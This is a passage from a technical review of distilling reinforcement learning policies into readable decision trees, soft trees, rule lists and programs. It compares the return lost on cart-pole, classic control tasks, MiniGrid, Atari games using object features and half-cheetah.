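The teacher adjusted the force smoothly and kept the pole almost vertical, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, rocking the pole between two tilted positions. A tree with constant leaves can apply only a limited set of forces, and if none of them is exactly right, it has to alternate between pushing too hard in each direction. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this could cause severe wear in real hardware. The reward doesn't reflect the switching because it counts only the steps survived.

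The size of this drawback is unclear because the paper plots the switching in force over time but gives no rate. The text puts the two tilted positions at about ±0.5 radians, which is impossible because the episode would have ended at 0.2095. Al-Tamari and Kadour also describe the result as a mathematical proof that the motion stays bounded, but fifty successful simulations do not prove this. They are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6% (at 95% confidence).

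They suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter. Linear leaves are another option, because they can reduce the force gradually to zero as the pole approaches upright. Bastani and colleagues' stable cart-pole controller from 2018 needed only two of them. This result suggests that the shaking comes from the constant leaves and not from using a tree, but two leaves may not be enough here because the 2018 work used a different simulator and teacher.

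Rapid switching between actions is easy to overlook in standard cart-pole because the only actions are full-strength pushes to the left or right. The neural teacher also has to alternate between them, so the student looks no worse by comparison.

### Which of these tasks need more than 32 leaves

Nobody has shown that any of the small classic control tasks requires a tree larger than the readable size. Three tests are enough for the 200-step version of cart-pole. On Acrobot, Li and colleagues found one-test trees that scored higher than their teacher. On Pendulum, Vos and Verwer trained a VIPER tree with at most 16 leaves. Its normalised return is about 0.95 if random play earns around −1,200, and it easily clears Kohler and colleagues' threshold.

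Conclusions about MountainCar and LunarLander are less certain. On MountainCar, plain copying with axis-aligned tests needed 83 leaves to match one particular teacher. A better algorithm might find a smaller tree, and no one has computed the best return possible with 32 leaves. On LunarLander, the preference for a small network suggests that trees are a poor fit, but it doesn't establish a minimum tree size.

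*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (2023), which distils shallow trees for classic control tasks, helps to explain why balancing is easy for them. It tracks how far the state is from the boundary of each test during an episode. In tasks with a balance point, some of these distances shrink to nearly zero and stay there, because the policy pushes in opposite directions on either side of the boundary and so holds the state close to it. A single well-placed boundary can therefore do most of the balancing. In MountainCar and Acrobot, all the tests serve to build up energy instead, and no distance settles near zero. Such tasks can still be easy for small trees, as the one-test trees for Acrobot show.

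Cart-pole results are weak evidence for harder tasks because cart-pole has four state variables and two actions, every episode starts close to balance, and the next push can correct most errors. The score is also capped at 200, so a tree that barely keeps the pole up can score the same as one that holds it steady.

Bastani and colleagues needed a decision tree with 3 nodes to get a perfect score on cart-pole, but one with 769 nodes to do so on Pong. Their tree for half-cheetah was far larger and still earned less return than the neural policy it was distilled from.

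## Soft trees, differentiable trees and rule lists

Most of the trees so far came from CART's greedy search. Researchers can also train a tree by gradient descent, like a neural network. They soften its tests so that small changes to its parameters cause small changes in its actions, and after training they replace the soft tests with hard ones so that people can read the tree. The return lost in this last step, which can be large, is the conversion loss.

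### How a soft tree chooses an action

A hard test sends a state one way or the other, while a soft test gives a probability of going each way. Alberto Suárez and James Lutsko proposed such trees for classification and regression in 1999, and Silva and colleagues brought them to reinforcement learning under the name differentiable decision trees. The probability that state s takes the "yes" branch at a node is

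p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·s − φ))).

Here β·s is a weighted sum of the state variables, φ is the threshold and α sets the steepness of the S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid. p is 0.5 when the sum equals the threshold and close to 1 when the sum is far above it. As α grows, the curve approaches a step and the node behaves more like a hard oblique test.

The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on its path. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree mixes them:

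π(a | s) = Σ over leaves of P(leaf | s) × P(a | leaf).

Tambwekar and colleagues work through a tree with three tests and four leaves. For their example state, the root gives 0.27 for "yes", and the nodes below it give 0.52 and 0.33. The leaves therefore get weights of 0.14, 0.13, 0.24 and 0.49. Two leaves lead to action A and two to action B, so A has a probability of 0.62 and B has 0.38. No single leaf accounts for the decision, since even the heaviest has less than half the weight.

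### Trainable but hard to read

Take a tree with one test, and let y₁ and y₀ be the probabilities of some action in the "yes" and "no" leaves. The tree's output is y₀ + p(y₁ − y₀), and its slope with respect to the threshold is

−α p(1 − p)(y₁ − y₀).

As long as the leaves differ, this slope is never zero, so every state gives some information about which way to move the threshold. In a hard tree, the slope is zero except where the threshold crosses a recorded state. However, the soft tree's slope contains the factor p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at the boundary to about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A steep node is therefore almost the same as the hard test that replaces it at conversion, but most states barely affect its training.

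Silva and colleagues also examined which learning algorithm suits these trees. They used a test case with four states in a line, where the best policy stays in the middle two by moving right in state 2 and left in state 3. With the leaves fixed at good values, training should bring the tree's threshold to 2.5. Under Q-learning, the updates cancel out at five thresholds, only one of which is 2.5. Under policy-gradient training, which raises the probability of actions that led to more reward, they cancel out at just one, either 2.465 or 2.535 depending on the starting state. An example with a single adjustable number is weak evidence about larger trees, but Silva and colleagues trained everything else with PPO because of this result.

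Reading a soft tree is much harder than training one. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, compare the root tests of two cart-pole trees. The hard tree asks whether ω ≤ −0.8. The soft tree computes the sigmoid of

−1.14x − 0.30v + 0.94θ + 0.11ω + 0.99.

To work out a soft tree's decision by hand, a reader must compute a weighted sum at every node and then combine the outputs of all the leaves. For a full tree of depth 7, that takes 127 weighted sums, whereas an ordinary tree of the same depth takes seven comparisons along a single path.

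### Soft trees fitted to a teacher

A soft tree can also learn by imitation. Youri Coppens and colleagues distilled deep reinforcement learning policies into soft trees in a 2019 workshop paper. Dahlin and colleagues trained their soft cart-pole trees this way, using 750 episodes from a network with 38,531 parameters. They interpret a tree by the size of its weights and observe, for example, that the root depends most heavily on the pole's angle. This method is rough, because a large weight on a variable that hardly changes can matter less than a small weight on one that changes a lot.

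*Cascading* trees are designed to use fewer, more useful weighted sums. *CDT* (2020) puts two soft trees in sequence. The first computes new variables from the state, and the second bases its decisions on them. The second tree can stay small because its nodes share these variables, but a reader first has to work out what each variable means.

Neither approach needs a special training algorithm. *SkillTree* (2024), which uses soft trees for long control tasks, notes that existing deep reinforcement learning algorithms can train both the nodes and the leaves.

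### Turning a soft tree into a hard one

Silva and colleagues convert a trained soft tree in four steps:

1. At each node, keep the variable with the largest weight and drop the rest.
2. Divide the threshold by that weight, so that it applies to the raw variable.
3. Replace the sigmoid with a yes-or-no test.
4. At each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

*CDT* uses the same rule for its nodes. An invented example shows how conversion can go wrong. A cart-pole node tests 2θ + ω > 0.02 with a steepness of 10. Its "yes" leaf pushes right with probability 0.9, and its "no" leaf pushes right with probability 0.2. Conversion keeps only θ and divides 0.02 by its coefficient, 2, which gives the test θ > 0.01.

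Now suppose the pole leans slightly right (θ = 0.05) but is already swinging back to the left (ω = −0.3).

| | Soft node | Converted node |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 2 × 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.2, below 0.02 | 0.05, above 0.01 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.10 | 1 |
| Probability of pushing right | 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.27 | 1 |
| Likely action | left | right |

The state is now on the other side of the split. The soft node would probably slow the swing, but the converted node speeds it up because its output no longer depends on the swing.

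The rule keeps the variable with the largest weight, which may not be the most influential one. In cart-pole, θ stays within about 0.21 of zero, while ω can be several times larger, so the dropped term in this example can easily be larger than the one that remains. Putting all variables on a common scale before training would reduce this problem.

Negative weights cause another problem. As printed, the formulas in both papers select the largest weight, not the largest in absolute value. In the soft root test quoted above, they select 0.94θ over −1.14x, so the test becomes θ > −1.05. An episode ends long before the pole leans that far, so every state takes the same branch and half of the tree is never used. Selecting by absolute value would give the test x < 0.87, which doesn't depend on the pole.

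*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) avoids conversion by adding a training penalty that concentrates each node's weights on a few variables. This makes the tests simpler, but the routing stays soft, so several paths still contribute to each action.

### Returns before and after conversion

Silva and colleagues trained soft trees directly on reward, without a teacher, and converted the best ones. They used four tasks: cart-pole with up to 500 steps, LunarLander, a simulation in which two drones follow two spreading wildfires, and a StarCraft II mini-game in which three units hunt for enemies. The wildfire score is a negative distance, so values closer to zero are better.

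| Task | Network | Soft tree | Converted tree | Soft rule list | Converted rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 |
| LunarLander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88.0 | 84.5 | −78.4 |
| Wildfire | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 |
| StarCraft II | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 |

For trees, the conversion loss is negligible on cart-pole, small on the wildfire task and 186 points on LunarLander. Tambwekar and colleagues cite this study as showing that conversion is possible without sacrificing quality, which is true on cart-pole but not on LunarLander.

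Before conversion, the soft trees did at least as well as the network on every task, but the networks were weak baselines. The best networks on cart-pole and LunarLander had no hidden layers, and Marton and colleagues' network later scored 241 on LunarLander. The study's headline result, a return up to seven times that of an ordinary tree, also relies on a weak baseline. The ordinary tree copied the best model's actions and averaged only 66.3 on cart-pole, where Marton and colleagues' copied trees of depth 5 averaged 446.

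The wildfire tree illustrates the benefit of a successful conversion. It ignores the south and east moves and checks only distances to the north and west. This suits the simulation, where fires always spread north-west, but a firefighter reading the tree could see at once that the policy would be useless if the wind changed.

Further training after conversion may not recover the lost return. *DiPRL* (2026) gives an example with programmatic policies, where gradient descent trains a weighted mixture of possible programs. An earlier method, π-PRL, discards all but the most likely program halfway through training. Its return dropped suddenly at that point and never recovered in the second half. *DiPRL* attributes this to the extracted program having lost too many branches to express a good policy. In this report's terms, that is a representation loss, which further tuning cannot remove.

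### Rule lists

A soft rule list is a soft tree with one long branch, so the same conversion works. In the table above, rule lists lost more than trees did on three of the four tasks. The StarCraft II list was the best policy before conversion and scored almost nothing after it.

One likely reason is that a state may have to pass many more tests in a long list than in a balanced tree, and any badly converted rule it reaches can wrongly apply to it. The best lists had 2 rules for cart-pole, 16 for LunarLander, 32 for the wildfire task and 8 for StarCraft II. LunarLander is the exception, where the converted list scored about 10 points more than the converted tree, a difference well within the reported spreads.

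Most of the evidence on the return gap for rule-list policies comes from these four tasks. Other work on rule lists mainly proposes methods and reports few returns.

Coppens et al. (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, extract rules from a trained policy. If the policy gives two actions nearly the same probability in some state, the algorithm accepts either as correct and uses whichever makes the rules simpler. This addresses the cause of the failure in Kohler and colleagues' four-cell grid, where the student copied an arbitrary choice between equally good actions.

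*Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias* (2011) describes an older method that learns decision lists for planning problems. The method adds one rule at a time, searching for rules whose actions have high estimated Q-values in the training states that no earlier rule covers. Li and colleagues follow a similar principle when they split on the cost of each action. The older method has no neural teacher, so its results don't measure the return lost in distillation.

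### Training a hard tree by rounding

Marton and colleagues' SYMPOL avoids conversion by using a hard tree from the start. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every state variable. The node selects the variable with the highest score, subtracts that variable's threshold from its value, applies the sigmoid and rounds the result to 0 or 1. If the selected variable is θ, with a value of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, the difference is 0.04 and its sigmoid is 0.51, which rounds to 1. The tree that chooses actions is therefore an ordinary axis-aligned tree throughout training.

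Rounding normally blocks gradient descent because its slope is zero almost everywhere. SYMPOL avoids this with a straight-through operator, which ignores the rounding when calculating how to change the threshold. In the example, SYMPOL uses the slope of the sigmoid instead, 0.51 × 0.49 ≈ 0.25. It handles the choice of variable the same way. The gradient is therefore calculated for a soft test, but the tree makes decisions with a hard one, so a step that follows the gradient may not improve the policy.

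Training hard trees is also unstable because changing one test near the root can send most states to different leaves. Marton and colleagues use several measures to stabilize training and tested the effect of removing each one. The scores below are averages over five control tasks, on a scale from about 0 for poor variants to 1 for the best.

| Version of SYMPOL | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.988 |
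| Without weight decay, which keeps variable choices flexible | 0.865 |
| Without growing amounts of experience between updates | 0.598 |
| Without growing batches | 0.372 |
| Without a separate neural network to estimate values | 0.080 |

The readable policy in the last row depends on an unreadable network during training. The network only scores how well actions turned out, so engineers can discard it afterwards.

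### Returns and tree sizes on control tasks

Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with two methods that produce a small tree after training, one by copying a network and the other by converting a soft tree. They trained each method five times for a million steps and tested each run on five episodes. Numbers in brackets are average node counts, including leaves.

| Task | Network | Copied tree, depth 5 | Copied tree, depth 8 | Soft tree | Converted soft tree | SYMPOL |
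|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 (62) | 476 (315) | 500 | 128 (14) | 500 (39) |
| Acrobot | −72 | −97 (57) | −75 (173) | −77 | −205 (17) | −80 (79) |
| LunarLander | 241 | −197 (60) | −150 (270) | −124 | −221 (20) | −57 (55) |
| MountainCar, continuous force | 95 | 97 (61) | 96 (312) | −4 | −10 (3) | 94 (23) |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 (62) | −854 (388) | −310 | −1,343 (29) | −323 (56) |

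Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), gives the same returns and sizes, so these remain the latest figures for SYMPOL.

When converted, the soft trees lost 372 points on cart-pole, 128 on Acrobot, 97 on LunarLander and 1,033 on Pendulum. They lost only 6 on MountainCar, but there the soft tree had not learned a useful policy. The cart-pole loss was even larger with A2C, a different training algorithm. The soft tree scored 500 and the converted tree scored 11, about the same as always pushing the cart one way.

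These cart-pole results are far worse than the 499.5 that Silva and colleagues reported. Tree size probably explains much of the difference. The best tree in Silva and colleagues' appendix had two leaves, whereas Marton and colleagues' soft tree had depth 7 and up to 127 tests that conversion could spoil. After Marton and colleagues removed tests that could never affect the outcome, the converted cart-pole trees had an average of only 14 of 255 possible nodes left. Such small trees would be expected if conversion often pushes thresholds outside the range of the variable.

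Marton and colleagues also chose each soft tree's settings based on its return before conversion. An engineer who wants a hard tree would train several soft trees, convert them all and keep the hard tree with the highest return, so the measured losses are probably larger than necessary.

Copying a network into a tree of depth 5 lost 54 points on cart-pole, 25 on Acrobot, 438 on LunarLander and 1,060 on Pendulum, and nothing on MountainCar. Marton and colleagues describe this baseline as a version of DAgger, but it is plain copying, because the trees learned only from 25 episodes recorded by the network. They also ran VIPER on the three tasks with discrete actions, where at depth 5 it scored 457 on cart-pole, −77 on Acrobot and −200 on LunarLander, so its weighted examples clearly helped only on Acrobot.

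The Pendulum figure is weak evidence about small trees in general. Vos and Verwer's small VIPER tree scored −207 on the same task, close to the score of Marton and colleagues' network. The VIPER tree's teacher was a DQN, which chooses among a fixed set of forces, whereas Marton and colleagues' network can apply any force. A tree fitted to that network's actions usually averages the forces in each leaf, so a leaf containing strong pushes in both directions outputs a weak push that helps in neither case. This averaging may explain why the copied trees scored −1,251, which is about as bad as random play.

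### Grid puzzles

Marton and colleagues ran the same comparison on MiniGrid, a set of puzzles in which an agent sees the objects on nearby squares and must reach a goal. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Puzzle | Network | Copied tree, depth 5 | Copied tree, depth 8 | Soft tree | Converted soft tree | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, random start | 0.963 | 0.583 | 0.845 | 0.966 | 0.662 | 0.964 |
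| Door and key | 0.963 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.959 | 0.654 | 0.959 |
| Gap in lava, small grid | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.839 | 0.262 | 0.951 |
| Gap in lava, larger grid | 0.760 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.953 | 0.381 | 0.953 |
| DistShift (lava strips) | 0.951 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.932 | 0.939 |

Distilling the network into a depth-5 tree lost almost no return in three of the five puzzles. Tests such as "is there lava ahead?" suit axis-aligned trees because they don't need slanted boundaries. In the larger lava puzzle, SYMPOL beat the network by 0.19, so a tree distilled from that network would have been imitating a weaker policy than SYMPOL's.

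The DistShift tree also shows why it helps to be able to read the policy that acts. Its original score of 0.939 did not reveal a problem, but by reading the tree, Marton and colleagues saw that the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava without ever looking for the goal. This worked because the goal was always in the same corner. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did the neural policies. A tree retrained with random positions checks for the goal and solves the changed puzzles.

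### Which losses direct training removes

Marton and colleagues claim that SYMPOL has no "information loss", meaning no mismatch between the policy in training and the policy in use. This is true by construction, because the two policies are the same tree. Their supporting statistic, Cohen's d, is less convincing. It is a difference in averages divided by the spread of the results, and values above 0.8 count as large. It averages 3.1 for converted soft trees, 3.4 for copied trees of depth 5 and −0.02 for SYMPOL.

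However, the statistic compares returns in validation runs with returns in later test runs, so it also includes differences unrelated to conversion. SYMPOL's return on LunarLander fell from −9 in validation to −57 in testing. Its average on this statistic is close to zero because a rise on MountainCar cancels falls on three other tasks. The tables above avoid this problem by using only test returns.

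Representation loss remains even when the mismatch is removed. SYMPOL's tree scores 298 points less than the network on LunarLander and 132 points less on Pendulum. Part of this gap may be extraction loss, because gradient descent can settle on a tree that is not the best of its size. SYMPOL's sensitivity to its stabilising measures suggests that this sometimes happens.

SYMPOL's results set a minimum for the extraction loss of the copied trees. Its trees have a maximum depth of 7, so the best tree of depth 8 must do at least as well (sampling error aside). On Pendulum, the copied tree of depth 8 falls 663 points short of the network, and at least 531 of those points are extraction loss. On LunarLander, the shortfall is 391 points, of which at least 93 are extraction loss and the other 298 are of unknown source.

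On LunarLander, the oblique trees in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) have 32 leaves, while VIPER needed more than 1,300 for a comparable return, which suggests that axis-aligned tests are a handicap there. The paper also trains hard trees without straight-through operators and reports that these operators reduce return. If so, some of SYMPOL's remaining gap is avoidable. But the paper's trees also use richer tests than SYMPOL's, so comparing the two methods would not isolate the effect of the operators.

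SYMPOL's trees also slightly exceed a readable size. They average 50.5 nodes, or about 26 leaves, and only the Acrobot trees average more than 32 leaves, at about 40. But a path can contain up to seven tests. Marton and colleagues report no results for SYMPOL with a depth limit of 5, so the loss from direct training at that depth is unmeasured.

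## Atari games played from object features

In the earlier control tasks, the state was a short list of meaningful numbers, such as an angle or a speed. An Atari game produces a screen image instead, and a tree that tests one pixel at a time can do little with it. In Pong, for example, a single pixel shows only whether the ball covers that spot. Researchers therefore nearly always give the tree the positions and speeds of the objects on the screen, and the published return gaps don't account for the difficulty of obtaining those numbers.

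### What the object features leave out

Most recent studies use OCAtari, a software wrapper that lists the objects in each frame with their coordinates. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* uses it to read the objects from the game's memory, which requires no image recognition. A real machine with a camera would need a trained detector, whose mistakes would lower the return. The detector would also usually be another uninterpretable neural network.

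The list can also omit something the teacher uses. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, but a tree can't react to the oxygen level if the list has no entry for it. In Ms. Pac-Man, object detectors may treat the walls as background, although the player needs them to navigate the maze. If two situations call for different actions but have identical features, no tree of any size can get both right.

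Bastani and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable for safety-critical systems. Most verification requires a model of how the system moves, and engineers have to write that model in terms of such features anyway.

### VIPER's Pong trees

For Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted the ball's position and velocity (two numbers each) from the images, along with the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. They call this a seven-dimensional state but list eight numbers, none of which describes the opponent's paddle. The tree chooses between up, down and stay. Its teacher was a deep Q-network that took the images as input and averaged a perfect 21.0 over 50 games.

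They fitted trees with depth limits from 4 to 16, using VIPER and DAgger, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score. The leaf counts and minimum depths below follow from the trees' node counts.

| Score | VIPER: nodes | Leaves | Depth, at least | DAgger: nodes | Leaves | Depth, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 16 | 4 | 127 | 64 | 6 |
| 20 | 127 | 64 | 6 | 3,459 | 1,730 | 11 |
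| 21 | 769 | 385 | 9 | 7,967 | 3,984 | 12 |

Only the first VIPER tree is small enough to read. It scored 0 on a scale from −21 to 21, which is 21 points, or half the range, below the teacher. The tree that scored 20 has twice as many leaves as the readable limit of 32, and the one with a perfect score has twelve times as many. A VIPER tree with 32 leaves would probably score between 0 and 20, so it would lose between just over 1 point and 21 points of return.

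Going from 20 to 21 points takes six times as many nodes. A full tree of depth 4, the lowest depth limit tested, has 31 nodes, so a smaller tree might also have achieved a draw.

VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's, probably because VIPER gives critical states more weight, and smaller trees are also faster to verify. Measuring robustness took under 3 seconds per state with VIPER's perfect tree and 36 to 40 seconds with DAgger's.

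### Tests that compare two objects

These trees are so large partly because the important facts in Pong are relations between objects. One oblique test of the difference in height can check whether the paddle is above the ball. An axis-aligned tree can approximate that test by dividing the ball's height into 16 bands and comparing the paddle's height with a different threshold in each band. This takes 31 tests and uses all 32 leaves of a readable tree, leaving none for the ball's speed or direction.

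*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* introduces INTERPRETER, which uses a simple form of oblique test. It adds the difference between every pair of features as a new variable, then runs an ordinary CART search. A test such as `Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.59` stays easy to understand because it measures a distance on the screen.

Seaquest has 172 features, which form about 14,700 pairs, and the fitting ran out of memory on games like it. INTERPRETER therefore first removes features that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the two Pong paddles. This leaves Seaquest with 54 features and about 1,400 pairs.

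The rest of the method is close to DAgger. It fits ten trees, adding 10,000 game steps before each fit, and keeps the tree that plays best. It then converts this tree into a Python program of if-else statements and merges redundant branches.

### INTERPRETER's results on eight games

The teachers were PPO networks trained for 20 million steps. The games sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, so a policy could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The size limit for programs ranged from 16 to 64 nodes, or about 8 to 32 leaves, which is small enough to read.

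With 16 nodes, INTERPRETER could beat the teacher on Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, it consistently matched or beat the teacher on six of the eight games. The paper calls the results on the other two comparable, but also says that no program of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher on Tennis. A readable program must therefore have matched the teacher on at least three of the remaining four games (Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo and Seaquest). The paper shows returns for individual games as curves and gives few exact scores.

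INTERPRETER prints a Pong program in full and reports its exact score, 15.5. The program has seven comparisons, so it had eight leaves before merging, and its longest path has four tests. Three of the comparisons test the vertical distance between paddle and ball. VIPER needed 16 leaves to draw at Pong. The results are only roughly comparable, because INTERPRETER's features include the opponent's paddle and the two studies used different teachers and versions of the game.

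If programs this small can beat the PPO teacher, it probably scored well below the 21 points that VIPER's teacher earned, which made it easier to match. The absence of a return gap on Pong therefore does not mean that eight leaves are enough for perfect play.

When the researchers allowed only axis-aligned tests instead of oblique ones, no tree of the sizes they tried came close to the teacher. This is consistent with VIPER, whose axis-aligned trees needed 127 nodes to score 20.

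### Do weighted examples help on Atari?

INTERPRETER's experiments disagree with VIPER's on another point. On Pong, trees trained with VIPER's weights did about as well as unweighted DAgger trees with the same number of nodes. The paper offers three possible reasons: its teacher did not supply well-estimated action values, its trees use oblique tests, and it limits the number of leaves instead of the depth. (It also says that Bastani and colleagues used their own implementation of Pong, but their comparison with DAgger was on the Atari game.)

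The first reason is plausible because weights computed from a PPO network reflect only the network's confidence. Bastani and colleagues' teacher was a deep Q-network, which estimates action values directly. The Atari teachers in Kohler and colleagues' 2025 benchmark were also deep Q-networks, and weighting helped there too. Nobody has tested the three explanations separately.

### Editing the programs

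A person can change one line of a readable program without retraining anything, and the INTERPRETER study includes three such edits.

Players are supposed to rescue divers in Seaquest, according to its manual, but the game gives the agent no reward for collecting one. The teacher learned to shoot enemies, and the 32-node program copied this behavior. The researchers added a rule at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when it has a diver on board, which raised the share of runs that saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. The return gap cannot measure this improvement, because a perfect copy of the teacher would also have ignored the divers.

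The printed Pong program has a different flaw. One of its tests uses the height of the opponent's paddle (`Enemy.y`), which is 99.9% correlated with the height of the ball (`Ball.y`). In a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, this test becomes misleading and the score drops. Replacing `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` prevented the drop and made no difference in the normal game.

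For Tennis, the researchers fitted one 32-node program for each side of the net and added a test that chooses between them. The combination did better than any single program of 32 or 64 nodes. It is itself a tree with about 32 leaves, and its first test compares two vertical positions, a test that a single tree could also have used. A better tree of the same size and kind therefore existed, so at least part of the shortfall on Tennis is extraction loss.

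In the same study, 19 machine learning practitioners rated four kinds of Pong policy and ranked INTERPRETER's first for explainability, interpretability and trust. But they were told they did not have to read the policies carefully, so the ratings mostly reflect first impressions.

### Thresholds for Pong and Seaquest

Kohler and colleagues' 2025 benchmark covers Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Seaquest. The average student scored far below its teacher on these games, but some students did much better on Pong. A tree gave the best trade-off between reward and simplicity on Pong, and only policies above a minimum level of simplicity solved the game. The threshold for solving it was 14 points, so a student could solve it while scoring 7 points less than a perfect teacher.

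No student reached the 2,000-point threshold for solving Seaquest. This doesn't contradict INTERPRETER, which matched or nearly matched a different teacher. A program can equal a weak PPO network without reaching 2,000 points.

Kohler and colleagues link the difference to the number of features, 20 for Pong and 180 for Seaquest. They trained a model to predict how simple the policies for a task would be, and the number of features was the most useful predictor under both of their measures. However, a linear policy or a network takes more time and memory with every added input, whether or not the game is harder. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much return a small tree loses.

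### Programs written by language models

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 use object features without a neural teacher. Instead, a language model writes the policy as a Python program and revises it based on how it plays. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) reports Atari scores competitive with deep reinforcement learning after much less training. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) applies the approach to eight games. *Code to Control* (2026) applies it to six, and one revision of its Pong program raised the score from −8 to 18 in the next episode.

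These programs are not distilled, so they have no return gap in the sense used here, and a score from one episode is weak evidence. The revisions are still informative. Successful ones added a prediction of where a moving object would soon be, or a tolerance around a target to stop the player moving back and forth. A program can calculate a future position in one line, while a tree with constant leaves has to approximate it with many thresholds.

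*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) makes only the high-level choice between learned skills readable. It tests this approach on Kangaroo and Seaquest and gives its neural baselines the same object features. This makes the comparison fairer, although, according to the paper, the baselines might perform differently if trained on images.

### Trees fitted to pixels and learned features

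*Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compares trees that use raw pixels with trees that use features learned by a neural network. The network separates an image into objects and describes each with a few numbers. The trees predict the teacher's advantage for an action, Q(s, a) − V(s).

The table gives the number of leaves and, in brackets, how much of the variance in the advantages the tree removes. Removing more variance is better.

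| Tree | Space Invaders | Assault |
|---|---|---|
| CART on pixels | 705 (0.050) | 642 (0.048) |
| CART on learned features | 375 (0.052) | 315 (0.057) |
| Look-ahead search on learned features | 76 (0.054) | 83 (0.075) |

Learned features halved the size of CART's trees. Replacing CART with a search that looks several splits ahead made the trees smaller by a further factor of about four or five. Even the smallest trees have more than twice as many leaves as a readable tree, which has 32.

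These figures can't be converted into a return gap because the study measures prediction quality, not game score. The tree also receives the action and the reward as inputs. If that reward follows the action, the tree can explain a decision afterwards but cannot make one. The closest evidence on returns from pixels comes from Dahlin and colleagues' car-racing game, where trees needed a depth of 16 to match the teacher on a single track.

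People can sometimes understand learned features. Liu and colleagues showed 12 practitioners how the picture in Flappy Bird, a game about steering a bird between pillars, changed as one feature varied. All 12 identified what the feature meant, though Liu and colleagues warn that this may not hold for every game. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses a convolutional network, a standard type for images, to extract features for Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. The 16 Road Runner features are labeled only x₁ to x₁₆, so readers face the same obstacle as with Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man tree.

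### Which games suit small trees

| Game | Trees with at most about 32 leaves |
|---|---|
| Asterix, Space Invaders | beat a PPO teacher with 8 leaves |
| Pong | beat a PPO teacher with 8 leaves; with axis-aligned tests, below 20 against a teacher scoring 21 |
| Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo | match a PPO teacher or come close |
| Seaquest | match a PPO teacher or come close, but no student reached 2,000 points in the 2025 benchmark |
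| Tennis | fall short of a PPO teacher |

The number of features doesn't predict whether distillation succeeds. A 16-node program could beat the teacher on Space Invaders, which has 188 features in Kohler and colleagues' version, while 64 nodes were not enough for Tennis, which has only 16 features.

In the games with the smallest successful programs, one or two relations between objects seem to determine most decisions. In 16-node programs, the most important variable for Pong was the vertical distance between paddle and ball, and for Asterix the vertical distance to the item to collect. In Tennis, the right response also depends on which side of the net the player is on, so a tree has to learn two strategies. Seaquest has 18 possible actions and combines shooting, dodging, rescuing divers and surfacing for air. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence comes from a handful of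 games, and the teacher policies varied in strength.

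## Simulated robots with continuous actions

An Atari player chooses from a short list of moves, and a leaf can specify any of them exactly. A simulated robot's motors take torques, which can be any number between two limits. A tree with constant leaves can give each motor only one torque per leaf, so it replaces a smooth controller with a step function.

### From a slope to a staircase

Suppose a motor should brake a joint with a torque of −2v, where v is the joint's speed and ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The correct torque falls smoothly from 1 to −1 as v increases. A tree with four leaves divides the speeds into four equal bands and gives each band its average torque: 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. When the joint is almost still, the correct torque is almost zero, but the tree applies a torque of 0.25 in one direction or the other, which is also its largest error. With L leaves, the largest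 error is 1/L.

The error shrinks much more slowly when several variables matter. If the torque depends equally on n variables, the tree has to split on all of them, and the largest error of an even grid of L leaves is L^(−1/n). With 32 leaves, that is 0.03 for one variable, 0.18 for two and 0.5 for five. Reducing it to 0.1 with five variables would take 100,000 leaves.

Real trees do better on half-cheetah than this estimate implies. With 17 state variables, the estimate would rule out any tree of practical size, but a running robot repeats roughly the same cycle of movements, and the tree needs leaves only for states on or near that cycle. The braking controller is a weighted sum, so a linear leaf would copy it exactly, however many variables it used.

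### VIPER on half-cheetah

The half-cheetah tree from the first section, which Bastani and colleagues distilled in 2018, lost about 4% of its PPO teacher's return (4,014 points against 4,189). It has 9,757 nodes, and its 4,879 leaves are about 150 times the readable limit. Its longest path has at least 13 tests, so a patient person could trace a single decision but couldn't read the whole policy.

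Bastani and colleagues report the result in one short paragraph, without a spread. They give no return for a smaller tree, so readers can't tell how quickly the return falls as the tree shrinks. They also don't explain how they computed VIPER's weights for this task. The weights depend on the value of the worst available action, which is easy to find among three actions but harder to find in a continuous range.

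### Ten teachers and their trees

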